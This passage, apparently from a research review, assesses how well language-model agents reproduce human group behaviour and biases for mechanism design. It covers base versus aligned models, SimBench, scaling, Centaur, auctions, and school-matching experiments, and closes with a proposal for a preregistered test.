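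Testing agents one at a time, or only in small groups, would have missed these effects. In large groups, every run ends the same way, and a designer could mistake that consistency for accuracy. Flint and colleagues had no human groups for comparison, so their results don't show whether people's choices would shift with group size in the same way. A designer whose simulation matches committees of four people would need human data from larger groups before trusting it to simulate an assembly of 400.

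### Conversation and individual prediction

Group results can also look human-like when the conversation that produced them doesn't. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* uses the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players make up a story together. The researchers measured creativity and cohesion in the text of 985 human games, then had language models play seven games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns as particular human games. The simulated groups were less creative and more cohesive, and simple personas didn't make them match the human groups. Seven games is a small sample, and the researchers call the work preliminary, but the result is consistent with the agreeable chatrooms that Bian and colleagues described.

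Predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee a good group forecast either. Suppose five of ten voters will vote yes. One simulation gets eight voters right but predicts that two "no" voters will vote yes, so it forecasts a 7–3 win. Another gets only six right, but its four errors cancel out, two in each direction, so it correctly forecasts a tie.

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, found a similar gap when using simple statistical models to predict the opinions of language-model agents. Adding information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings drawn from published data, but it improved group forecasts only for some of the questions and networks tested. This is partly because a simulation builds each round on its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate. Itkin's data came only from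 artificial agents, but the same problem could arise in a simulation of people.

### When the group result is enough

There is a reasonable case for ignoring individuals altogether. A city forecasting how much a voluntary fund will raise next year under the same rules doesn't need to know who will give. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a matching group result may be informative for such a forecast if conditions are close to those already tested. Wu and colleagues add that simulations can reproduce broad patterns even when their agents are too alike. In a game where players guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people but chose the less popular ones far too rarely, so a researcher could have learned which guesses were common but not how common they were.

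However, if the rules aren't changing, last year's total may be as good a forecast of the fund as a simulation. A designer usually wants to know what will happen under different rules, and then individual behaviour can matter a lot.

A designer can also ignore how individuals behave if a mechanism performs about equally well across the plausible range of behaviour. Gode and Sunder's auction would not meet this condition, because it was efficient when random traders couldn't trade at a loss but not when they could.

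### Four levels to check

A designer who can't show that behaviour is unimportant should compare simulated and human groups at four levels:

| Level | What to compare | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Group result | Average cooperation, revenue or who wins, including how it changes over time | Always |
| Spread | How much individuals differ from one another | The rule singles people out, as expulsion does, or depends on extremes, as an auction price does |
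| Decision rule | How choices depend on what people know and what others just did | The rule changes what people see or whom they deal with |
| Response to a rule change | The difference between results under two rules | The designer is choosing between rules |

Researchers often compare only averages. In the review by Wu and colleagues, all 14 studies that had a benchmark compared averages, but only 9 looked at spread.

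The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment provides a small test of the fourth level, because reshuffling neighbours is a rule that a designer could adopt. On the lattice, average cooperation was about 8 points lower with reshuffling among people and 5 points lower among agents, so the simulated change was in the right direction. On the uneven network, it was 8 points lower among people but 5 points higher among agents. The simulated figures for reshuffling come from single runs, so the exact size of the agents' changes is uncertain. Still, a designer who relied on Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' simulation would have reshuffled the uneven network to increase cooperation, although the human results suggest not doing so. Comparing agents' average cooperation with people's under each rule separately wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the agents followed the human figures most closely on the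 uneven network with reshuffling.

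## Whether current models reproduce human biases

A faithful simulation needs a model that makes roughly the same mistakes as people, about as often. Current models do this for some decisions but not others, depending largely on whether the model is base or aligned and whether people are making a single choice or responding to a history of earlier ones.

### Base and aligned models

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested whether the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant also makes it worse at predicting people's decisions. They tested 120 pairs of openly available models, each a base model and an aligned version from the same developer, first on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games and then on one-shot games and lotteries.

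For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and everything that had happened before the person chose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigned 54 percent to "accept", 36 percent to "reject" and 10 percent to other words, the researchers counted that as a 60 percent chance of acceptance (54 ÷ (54 + 36)). The model whose predictions correlated more closely with people's choices won the comparison.

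| Setting | What people decided | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a share of a sum that lost value each round | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy after a seller's message about quality | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | Whether to cooperate, or which option to coordinate on | 81 | 13 |
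| One-shot two-option games | Which option to choose | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | Which of two gambles to take | 28 | 62 |

Each row leaves out some of the 120 pairs of models. The researchers dropped pairs that put too little probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which neither model predicted people's behavior even moderately well.

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with aligned models in repeated games. The prompt format doesn't explain this, since base models still won about five times as often as they lost when both models received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that developers use for aligned models. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned models, which lost 105 of those 108 comparisons.

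Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. In a repeated game, people bluff, hold grudges and punish those who have cheated them, and the raters who judge an assistant's answers are unlikely to reward such behaviour. In the standard theory of this training, the aligned model's probability for an answer is proportional to

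base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where the reward reflects the raters' approval and β limits how far training can move the model. Suppose a base model expects a cheated player to retaliate 40 percent of the time and forgive 60 percent of the time. If the exponential term is six times larger for forgiveness, the aligned model will expect retaliation only 10 percent of the time. It still has the information that people retaliate, but gives it much less weight.

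The results for one-shot games fit this explanation. People's choices in these games were fairly close to equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.62, and aligned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium than base models' (0.41 against 0.28). If alignment had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, aligned models should have predicted people's choices less accurately than base models here too.

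The same change appears within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion followed the same pattern, but the aligned models' first-round leads (39 to 33 and 30 to 23) were small enough to be due to chance.

A higher correlation doesn't guarantee a better simulation. A model that overestimated every acceptance rate by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as one that got every rate right. The models also predicted each choice after reading the person's actual choices in earlier rounds, so their errors couldn't accumulate as they can in a simulation.

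### One-shot and repeated mechanisms

Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for interactions with several rounds and consider aligned models suitable for one-shot decisions. A designer following this advice would use a base model to simulate a common fund with monthly contributions, and an aligned model for a one-time sale or referendum.

By Shapira and colleagues' explanation, the number of rounds matters only because people tend to follow theory more closely in one-shot games. Second-price auctions are an exception because most people overbid in them, and GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bids did not match this behavior. Aligned models may therefore predict behavior poorly in one-shot mechanisms that people find confusing, which is where designers most need simulations. Shapira and colleagues list auctions among the settings still to be tested.

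Some mechanisms are also hard to classify. The Lost at Sea groups voted only once, but their conversation before the vote gave them a kind of history.

Base models are also awkward to use. In the experiments, they needed a rigid prompt that ended partway through a formatted answer. With looser wording, the probability they gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. The companies behind the main commercial models don't release base versions, so a designer who wants one has to use an open model.

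### Consensus and divided opinion

A broader test gives a more favourable picture of aligned models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 existing collections of human answers, covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group had given each answer. Their score is roughly

100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of an even split)

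where the error is the share of answers that would have to move to turn the prediction into the human result. Suppose people split 80–20 on a question with two options. Guessing 50–50 is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 68–32 is off by 12, so it scores 60. (The published score divides by the average error of an even split across a whole collection, so that evenly divided questions don't cause division by zero.)

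The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On the 80–20 question, that score would mean predicting about 62–38 or 98–2. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, so a designer would have done better to assume that people split evenly than to use those models.

Scores differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The five model settings that did best on American opinion surveys scored between 59 and 67 on them, but between −18 and 16 on choices between gambles, and below zero on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for gain. These low scores are a problem for anyone simulating a common fund, where a few selfish members can determine whether everyone else contributes.

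The gambling result does not contradict the lottery result of Shapira and colleagues, who compared two versions of the same model. An aligned model can predict people better than its base version does and still predict them badly.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their aligned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, alignment improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided, and alignment made predictions worse above about 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale of disagreement (a split of about 76–24 on a two-option question). Hu and colleagues attribute this to alignment making a model better at following instructions but also concentrating its predictions on too few answers.

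Aligned models are more likely to give one faction too much support when a group is divided. This is a problem for mechanism design because a rule is also most likely to change the result when people are divided. If 95 percent of a committee wants the same chair, nearly any voting rule will elect that person, but if the committee is split three ways, the winner may depend on the rule.

*SimBench* also qualifies the case for base models, because among larger models the aligned versions did better overall. The largest aligned Qwen 2.5 model, for example, scored 27.6, compared with 13.3 for its base version. This may be partly because the researchers asked aligned models to state percentages, having found that this worked much better for them than reading off word probabilities. Shapira and colleagues read off word probabilities for both kinds of model, which may have inflated the base models'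 lead in repeated games. But their method can't easily explain the whole lead, since aligned models won the one-shot games under the same method.

*SimBench* uses only single questions that people answered alone, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would simulate a group whose members respond to one another.

### Whether larger models help

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that larger models are likely to eliminate the remaining errors on many tasks, but not on all. They tested 85 small base models, trained with different amounts of computation, against human data from an international survey of values, an American study that followed people over decades, and Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text.

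They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to what people chose. In all three tests the loss fell along a predictable line:

log(loss) ≈ a + b × log(computation)

With a slope b of −0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would cut the loss by about a fifth. Ziems and colleagues then used 35 larger base models to estimate how prediction accuracy depends on loss. In one learning experiment, they estimated that about 40 times more computation would raise accuracy from 72 to 90 percent.

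For at least a third of the psychology experiments, however, they don't expect increasing model size alone to help much. These include experiments on risk aversion, and one in which people learned about several options whose rewards were related. They found similar failures after training seven models on Psych-101 itself, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In four of the five hardest experiments, including one on risky choices, the largest models did not do significantly better than the smallest. Larger models did do better in two easier experiments after the same training, so a faulty training method probably isn't the explanation.

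For a designer, the result on risk may be less discouraging than it sounds. In all but one of the problem experiments, the difficulty was that a lower loss didn't reliably bring higher accuracy. But a model can improve without its accuracy rising. Suppose 70 percent of people take the safer of two gambles, and one model gives that choice a probability of 95 percent while another gives it 70 percent. Both will predict "safe" every time and be right 70 percent of the time. The second has a much lower loss (0.61 against 0.93), and only the second would give a designer the correct share of people who will play safe.

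Ziems and colleagues also note that a person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next. Simulations of cognitive biases did not, as a class, fail to improve with model size, and the type of experiment poorly predicted whether larger models would do better.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which has agents take part in published human studies, finds that larger models don't reliably match people better, and that the agents' setup has a large effect. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that error generally fell with size among seven Qwen 3.5 models, although the largest differed significantly from people and the smallest did not. In the models tested, simulated beliefs also changed more readily than people's did, which could make discussion in a simulated committee look more persuasive than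 it is.

### Prompting for a bias

The easiest way to correct a model that lacks a bias is to prompt it to show that bias. Yee and Sharma tried this in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test was of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Economists measure it with a number, λ. Someone with a λ of 2 would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $200, assuming nothing else about the bet mattered.

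| | λ | Gain needed to risk $100 on a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Models without a profile | 1.12 to 1.90 | $112 to $190 |
| Human benchmark | 2.25 | $225 |
| Models given a loss-averse profile | 3.0 | $300 |

The profile moved the models in the right direction, but too far. By these figures, the models without a profile would accept a coin toss that paid $200, while a typical person would refuse it. If the toss paid $250, a typical person would accept it, but the models with the profile would refuse. Either version could mislead a designer who is deciding how large a prize will persuade people to take a risk.

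Mixing the two kinds of agent would not necessarily help. If half the agents had a λ of 1.5 and half had a λ of 3.0, the average would match the human 2.25, but half would accept the $200 bet and half would refuse it. Whether people split the same way depends on how much λ varies among them.

Yee and Sharma also measured the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The human benchmark was 1.6 and the models scored between 0.01 and 0.21, which they describe as less bias than people show. The usual measure divides the rate at which investors sell winners by the rate at which they sell losers, so a score of 1 means no bias. If Yee and Sharma used this measure, the models had a strong bias in the opposite direction, and a profile would have to reverse that bias rather than strengthen a weak human-like one.

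They conclude that language models may be useful for mechanism design because researchers can calibrate the models' biases. But to calibrate them, a designer needs a measurement of the same biases in people, preferably from a decision like the one the mechanism will involve.

### Setting a minimum price

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compares prompting a model to act more like people with showing it what people did. Agents played the seller in a second-price auction, choosing a reserve price, or minimum bid, from 0 to 100 in each of 60 rounds. They knew the number of bidders (1, 4, 7 or 10) and the distribution of the bidders' values, and learned their profit after each round. The study compared 40 agents per model with people from an earlier experiment and gave the agents those participants' age, gender and field of study.

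The best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders, because the reserve only affects the seller's income when at most one bidder's value is above it. The seller is then in effect offering a fixed price to a single buyer. People nevertheless raised their reserve prices steadily, from about 15 with one bidder to nearly 40 with ten. The three models tested, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet, raised theirs as the number of bidders increased to four, then kept them roughly level.

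Feng and colleagues describe the models' strategy as more rational than people's. That is partly true of the pattern but not of the prices themselves. If F(r) is the probability that a bidder's value is below r, and f(r) is the corresponding density, the best reserve price satisfies

r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r)

For the two distributions in the experiment, the best reserve price is about 42 when low values are common and 63 when high values are common. The models were more cautious than people, setting average reserves between 16 and 23, below both the human average of 27 and the best prices. With one bidder, GPT-4o set a reserve of about 2. When low values are common, that earns about 1.5 per round on average, compared with 10.5 at the best price.

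Feng and colleagues then told the agents to seek or avoid risk. In a separate condition, they showed GPT-4o each person's prices and results from the first 30 rounds and had it continue for the remaining 30. The last column of the table gives the distance between the distribution of prices and the human one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Sellers | Average reserve price | Rounds with a sale | Profit per round | Distance from people |
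|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 76% | 32.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, no intervention | 16 | 94% | 33.0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, told to seek risk | 82 | 8% | 5.8 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, told to avoid risk | 21 | 63% | 31.9 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, shown 30 human rounds | 27 | 76% | 33.5 | 0.05 |

The instruction to seek risk caused a much larger overshoot than the loss-averse profile did. Both versions of Claude also overshot when given this instruction, though by less. This made one part of their behaviour worse, but the instruction also led them to raise their reserve prices with the number of bidders, as people do.

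In the first two rows, GPT-4o and people earn nearly the same profit, because with several bidders, competition usually sets the price. They differ greatly in how often the item sells. A marketplace deciding whether to let sellers choose their own minimum price would expect 6 percent of items to go unsold if it relied on GPT-4o, but 24 percent went unsold when people set the minimum.

Imitation worked much better than instruction and restored most of the variety in prices. In a typical round, people's prices were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 34 different numbers. The equivalent for GPT-4o was fewer than three without help and about 25 after it had seen human rounds. Even then, GPT-4o varied its prices too little from round to round, and in one published example it missed a person's sudden change of strategy.

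This success may not require much understanding of sellers. GPT-4o did just as well when the researchers shuffled the order of the human rounds, which suggests that it relied mainly on which prices each person tended to choose. A program that picked at random from a person's first 30 prices would be a useful comparison, because it might do nearly as well. This kind of imitation also requires data from human rounds, which don't exist for a rule nobody has tried.

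### Centaur

A more ambitious fix is to train a model on enough human choices to teach it how people decide in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including its instructions and each participant's choices and results, and trained the model to give a higher probability to the choices people made.

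They then tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data, and it predicted their next choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues also report that it worked on experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar topic. They suggest using it to try out studies before recruiting people, which is close to what a mechanism designer wants.

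Critics in cognitive science doubt that Centaur is ready to simulate people. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise the collection of experiments but object to the model. They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test it severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter most to psychologists. They also argue that it lacks basic human limits, so it behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives absurd instructions. Finally, they argue that even accurate predictions would not explain how people think.

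O'Grady's (2025) news article in Science, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, gives two examples of the second objection. In the critics' tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. It would also respond in a millisecond if prompted to. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted beyond its training data.

For mechanism designers, the second objection is the most serious. A new mechanism is a new set of instructions, so a model that mishandles changed instructions may mispredict how people would behave under it. Perfect memory could also matter in a repeated auction, where a real bidder forgets most of what rivals did 20 rounds ago. The third objection is less serious because designers can use a prediction without an explanation, although an explanation would help them judge whether the prediction will hold when the rules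 change.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply, but they concede part of the point about coverage in their own article. They describe the collection as mostly about learning and individual decisions, and list social psychology and economic games among the subjects still to be added. Ziems and colleagues count 44 percent of the experiments as tasks in which one person, with no rivals to outbid or colleagues to persuade, tries to earn as much as possible by choosing repeatedly between options.

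Independent tests of Centaur have been less favourable than the original ones. It did not reproduce human play in the 11–20 game. In *SimBench*, it scored 8.5, better than the base version of Llama 3.1 70B but only about half the 16.6 of the ordinary aligned version. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary alignment did well on questions where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. They suggest that a better simulator would have to combine these strengths, which nobody has yet done convincingly.

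*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a related commercial system that sorts people into 400 clusters by their public writing and trains a separate version of Google's Gemma 4 12B for each. The system predicts survey answers fairly well by the company's own measurements, but Dahiya did not test it on games or on groups.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested whether models released in the second half of 2026 reproduce human biases. Even recent studies often use much older models. For example, *Mimicry without understanding* (August 2026) used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B to study how models copy loss aversion from reports of human experiments.

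The older results are mixed. The findings on scale suggest that newer models will predict opinions better, at least for populations that appear often in English-language text. But in the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, base models' lead over aligned models in repeated games was wider among larger models. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. More capable aligned models may therefore remain poor substitutes for people who bluff and retaliate.

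Longer reasoning does not seem to help either. In *SimBench*, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet room to reason lowered its score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and a higher reasoning setting raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is poorly suited to simulating answers that people often give by rule of thumb.

A designer can check a new model for some biases before using it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) uses a fixed set of 30 questions about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Each question has one version designed to trigger the bias and one without the trigger, so the difference between the answers shows how strongly the model responds. A set this small would be quick to run on each new release. It would not show whether a model overbids in an auction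 or expects other voters to be prejudiced. To test for those, a designer would have to repeat an experiment that researchers have already run with people.

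## Whether agreement on tested mechanisms extends to untested ones

A simulation is most useful for a rule that no human group has tried, but then there are no human results to check the simulation against. For example, a city that has used two methods of assigning school places has records of how people behaved under each. If it designs a third, its only evidence is the simulation's results and how closely the simulation matched people's behavior under the first two.

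Hullman and colleagues find that researchers differ widely in how far they extend agreement between simulated and human results. Some assume only that it will hold after a small change, such as a few more rounds of the same game. Others would use a model to study people nobody can survey, including people from the past. Agreement may not carry over because the model memorized the old results instead of predicting them, or because the new rules change how people behave.

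### Remembered experiments

Language models are trained on text that includes textbooks and journal articles, so a model's training data may include the experiment that a researcher uses to test it, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) note that a formal guarantee would require human data that played no part in building the model, which they think is impossible to ensure with existing data. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs that a model has memorized the experiment.

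One method is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes a bad one. In the 11–20 game, for example, a researcher could cut the bonus for undercutting the other player from 20 to 1. Asking for 20 would then guarantee 20, and no other request could earn more. A model that still asks for 17 or 19 is probably repeating what it knows about the old game. Switching to 20 would show only that the model can read payoffs, and it might still differ from people in a harder version.

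Researchers can also keep the payoffs and rename the setting. If the model's answers change, the names were affecting them. People respond to names too, so researchers need a human comparison to tell whether the change is a fault. Renaming may not hide a famous experiment, since models correctly identified the purpose of about half the studies in Zhou and colleagues' PIMMUR tests.

The strongest protection is to run the human experiment after the model's training cutoff, because the model can't have read results that didn't exist. This may not work for later models, which could train on the published results.

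Memorized training data can make a simulation look either more or less human. A model trained on text about second-price auctions may reproduce the overbidding reported there, or it may follow the textbook advice to bid one's value.

### Lucas's argument

A pattern that people follow under one set of rules may also disappear under another. The economist Robert Lucas argued this in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Those models described how people had saved, hired and invested in the past, so their predictions for a new policy depended on people continuing to behave the same way. Lucas objected that people had adapted to the old policy and would adapt again to the new one.

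With three bidders whose values lie between $0 and $49, equilibrium bidding brings the seller $24.50 on average under both first-price and second-price rules. A model that had learned from first-price auctions only that people bid two-thirds of their value would predict about $16.30 for a second-price auction, because it would miss that people bid differently under the second-price rule.

Lucas's argument suggests basing predictions on things that a new policy does not change, such as people's preferences, and deriving behaviour from them. Manning and Horton claim that his criticism applies less to language-model agents than to older kinds of model, because agents can read a new rule and reason about its consequences. This helps only if the reasoning changes the agents' choices as it would change people's. GPT-4o's bids barely differed between first-price and second-price auctions, which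 is close to following a fixed habit.

A prompt can introduce the same weakness. In a dictator game, one person alone decides how to divide a sum with another. Suppose people offer between $6 and $9 out of $20. Manning and Horton point out that an agent told to pick a random number in that range would match them, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An agent told that it is self-interested but fair might match people just as well, and could also apply that instruction to $5.

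### General social agents

Manning and Horton try to find instructions that still match people's behaviour when the rules change. They take candidate instructions from a theory of behaviour, choose the mixture that best matches how people play one game, and check that mixture on a different game before using it to predict behaviour in a new one.

For the 11–20 game, they wrote ten instructions for GPT-4o, most of which describe how many steps ahead an agent thinks. They weighted the instructions to match the choices of the 108 people in the original experiment. Agents who think one to three steps ahead received 47 percent of the weight, and agents who vary between zero and five steps 34 percent. They then tested the same mixture on the experiment's two versions with changed rules. The table shows how far the agents' choices were from people's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when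 two distributions are identical.

| Agents | Original game | 20 also wins the bonus against 11 | Fixed cost for any request below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Chosen mixture | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

For comparison, the researchers made agents that always picked one assigned number. A mixture of these agents matched people perfectly in the original game but did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o in both changed versions. Even the best mixture of agents playing historical figures, which was 89 percent Julius Caesar, couldn't match people in the original game.

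Manning and Horton next wrote four new games with ranges of 1–10 or 1–7, registered their plans and ran the agents before collecting choices from 955 people. The mixture's prediction error was 53 to 73 percent lower than that of uninstructed GPT-4o. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new participants' choices better than the original participants' choices did.

Their largest test used a family of about 883,000 games that differed in the range of numbers, the guaranteed points, the size of the bonus and the condition for winning it. In some games both players won the bonus by choosing the same number, and in others by choosing numbers with an even sum. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had the agents play them, without adjusting the mixture. The final human sample was 4,249 people, who each played one game.

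The next table shows how much more probability the agents gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did, on average:

| Alternative | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to others who think fewer steps ahead | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 times |

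By these figures, giving every option the same probability predicted people's choices better than uninstructed GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model or equilibrium did, so beating those three was easier than it sounds. The agents' choices were still informative. About 24 percent of people chose the option that the agents chose most often, while a random guess would have been right about 9 percent of the time.

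Because the researchers sampled the games at random, their result holds on average across the whole family, but not necessarily for any single game, or for a voting rule or an auction outside the family. In every game, two players each made a single choice and never communicated. The study also had only about three people per game, too few to show whether the agents would correctly rank two particular games by a measure such as how often players win the bonus. But more than 300 people played under each of the 11 bonus conditions, so a new analysis of the same data could test whether the agents rank those conditions correctly.

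### Three matching mechanisms

Unadjusted agents can get even a simple ranking wrong. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several mechanisms, including deferred acceptance and two alternatives designed to give students schools they like better.

In an invented example, three schools have one place each. Student 1 prefers school B, then A, then C. Students 2 and 3 both prefer A, then B, then C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2, and school B gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3.

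Under deferred acceptance, student 3 provisionally takes A from student 2. Student 2 then takes B from student 1, who takes A from student 3. This leaves student 1 at A, student 2 at B and student 3 at C. Students 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping. They lost the places they prefer because student 3 briefly held a place at A.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds such cases, removes the claim that caused the problem and reruns the procedure. Without student 3's claim on A, student 1 gets B and student 2 gets A, while student 3 still gets C. But this mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

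Under top trading cycles, each student points to their favourite school and each school points to its highest-priority student. Student 1 points to school B, which points to student 2. Student 2 points to school A, which points back to student 1. The two students trade priorities and get the schools they wanted. This mechanism is strategy-proof, but it can leave a student without a place at a school that ranks them above a student it admitted.

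### Truth-telling by agents and people

Hoshino and colleagues simulated markets with five participants on each side, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a participant as truthful only if the submitted ranking matched the true one exactly. They also tested random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in a random order from whatever is left.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
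|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows allow the closest comparison, because Hoshino and colleagues took the instructions and preferences from the human experiment. People were about 15 points more truthful under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance than under the ordinary one. The agents were more truthful than people under both, but their truthfulness was higher under the ordinary version, so a designer who wanted truthful rankings and relied on the agents would choose that one.

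Memory may be part of the reason. The prompts didn't name the mechanisms or say which strategies were best, but some agents mentioned both in their reasoning. Hoshino and colleagues see this as an opportunity for designers to publish explanations of a mechanism that future models could learn from. But the same knowledge would make a simulation of families choosing schools less realistic, since few families know matching theory. The agents might also have worked out the best strategy from the instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

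The researchers also described the same markets in three ways, as matching workers with companies, students with high schools, or parents with nurseries. Across all the mechanisms, 58 percent of agents were truthful in the job market and 62 percent in each of the other two. GPT accounted for much of the difference. Nobody ran the three versions with people, so it isn't known whether people would respond to the different settings as the agents did.

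### Simpler interfaces

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simpler interfaces and explanations help agents choose well. Besides their auctions, they had four older models rank four schools under deferred acceptance. The models put 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding a short statement that a rejection only redirects an application reduced this to 0.2 percent, and describing the possible outcomes step by step reduced it to 1.7 percent.

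Prompting simulated bidders to think more didn't always improve their bids. In second-price auctions, asking them to consider what their rivals would do raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of written plans that used worst-case language from 2 to 43 percent, but had no detectable effect on their bids. So a designer can't judge an untested rule by how well simulated participants explain it.

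As far as Zhu and colleagues know, one of their mechanisms had never been tested in experiments with either people or agents. In this version of deferred acceptance, students are asked one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left, and they get the place at once if they say yes. Claude answered wrongly 8.2 percent of the time and Gemma 1.4 percent, while Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors. These rates can't be compared directly with those for the usual version, which measure the share of pairs that the models ranked wrongly, so it is still unknown how the two versions rank even in simulation.

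### Agents as delegates

Hoshino et al. and Zhu et al. both studied agents as delegates that make decisions on a user's behalf. A delegate should avoid human mistakes, so neither team tried to make its agents err like people. Their results can show how ordinary agents respond to a rule and, where human data exist, how that response differs from people's. They can't show that a sentence that helps agents would help families as much, or at all. Zhu et al. tested ideas about what people find simple on agents, whereas a designer needs to use agents' behavior to predict people's.

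The reversed ranking is therefore evidence against using unadjusted agents to compare matching mechanisms for people. It doesn't rule out using agents built to reproduce human misunderstandings. Manning and Horton's mixture predicted people much better than uninstructed GPT-4o did, and someone could try a similar method with the mistakes people make in school choice.

### A decisive test

In a convincing test, researchers would publish a simulated ranking of new mechanisms before any human group tried them. Shah and colleagues' predictions about clock framing and closing rules did not meet this standard, because relevant human results already existed.

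School choice would be a practical place to start. Researchers could define a large family of rules that vary how many schools a student may list, whether students submit a ranking or answer questions, and how the instructions explain rejection. They would draw ten untried rules at random, so that nobody could favour those a model simulates well. They would then fix the model version, the prompts and the measure of success, run the simulation, and register its ranking of the ten rules. Registration would prevent them from revising the prompts until the ranking matched the human results.

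Ranking ten rules would provide much stronger evidence than ranking five auctions, as Shah and colleagues did. A random ranking of five has about a 12 percent chance of matching the human order at least as well as GPT-4o's ranking did (a Kendall's tau of 0.60), while a random ranking of ten has less than a 1 percent chance of matching that closely.

Each human participant would then use one rule, assigned at random. If success means truthful ranking and each person makes a single decision without seeing anyone else's, about 390 people per rule would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two rules. Testing ten rules would take about 3,900 people, fewer than Manning and Horton recruited. Rules that let people talk or react to one another would require far more people, because each group would count as one observation.

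The researchers should also report how much a designer would lose by following the simulation, since Kendall's tau gives serious and trivial mistakes the same weight. In the matching study, choosing whichever of the two deferred-acceptance mechanisms the simulation ranked higher would have reduced human truth-telling by about 15 points. They should calculate the same loss for rankings based on theory and on experts' guesses, because a simulation that does no better than those adds little.

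When a company replaces the model, the researchers would need to repeat the test with new rules from the same family, because the new model may have been trained on the earlier results. The new model may also play too well to be useful, as Zhu and colleagues found that newer models bid almost perfectly in second-price auctions. Manning and Horton's study comes closest to this design. They used new games, registered their plans and collected human choices afterwards, but they used only GPT-4o and didn't test whether the agents could rank the games.
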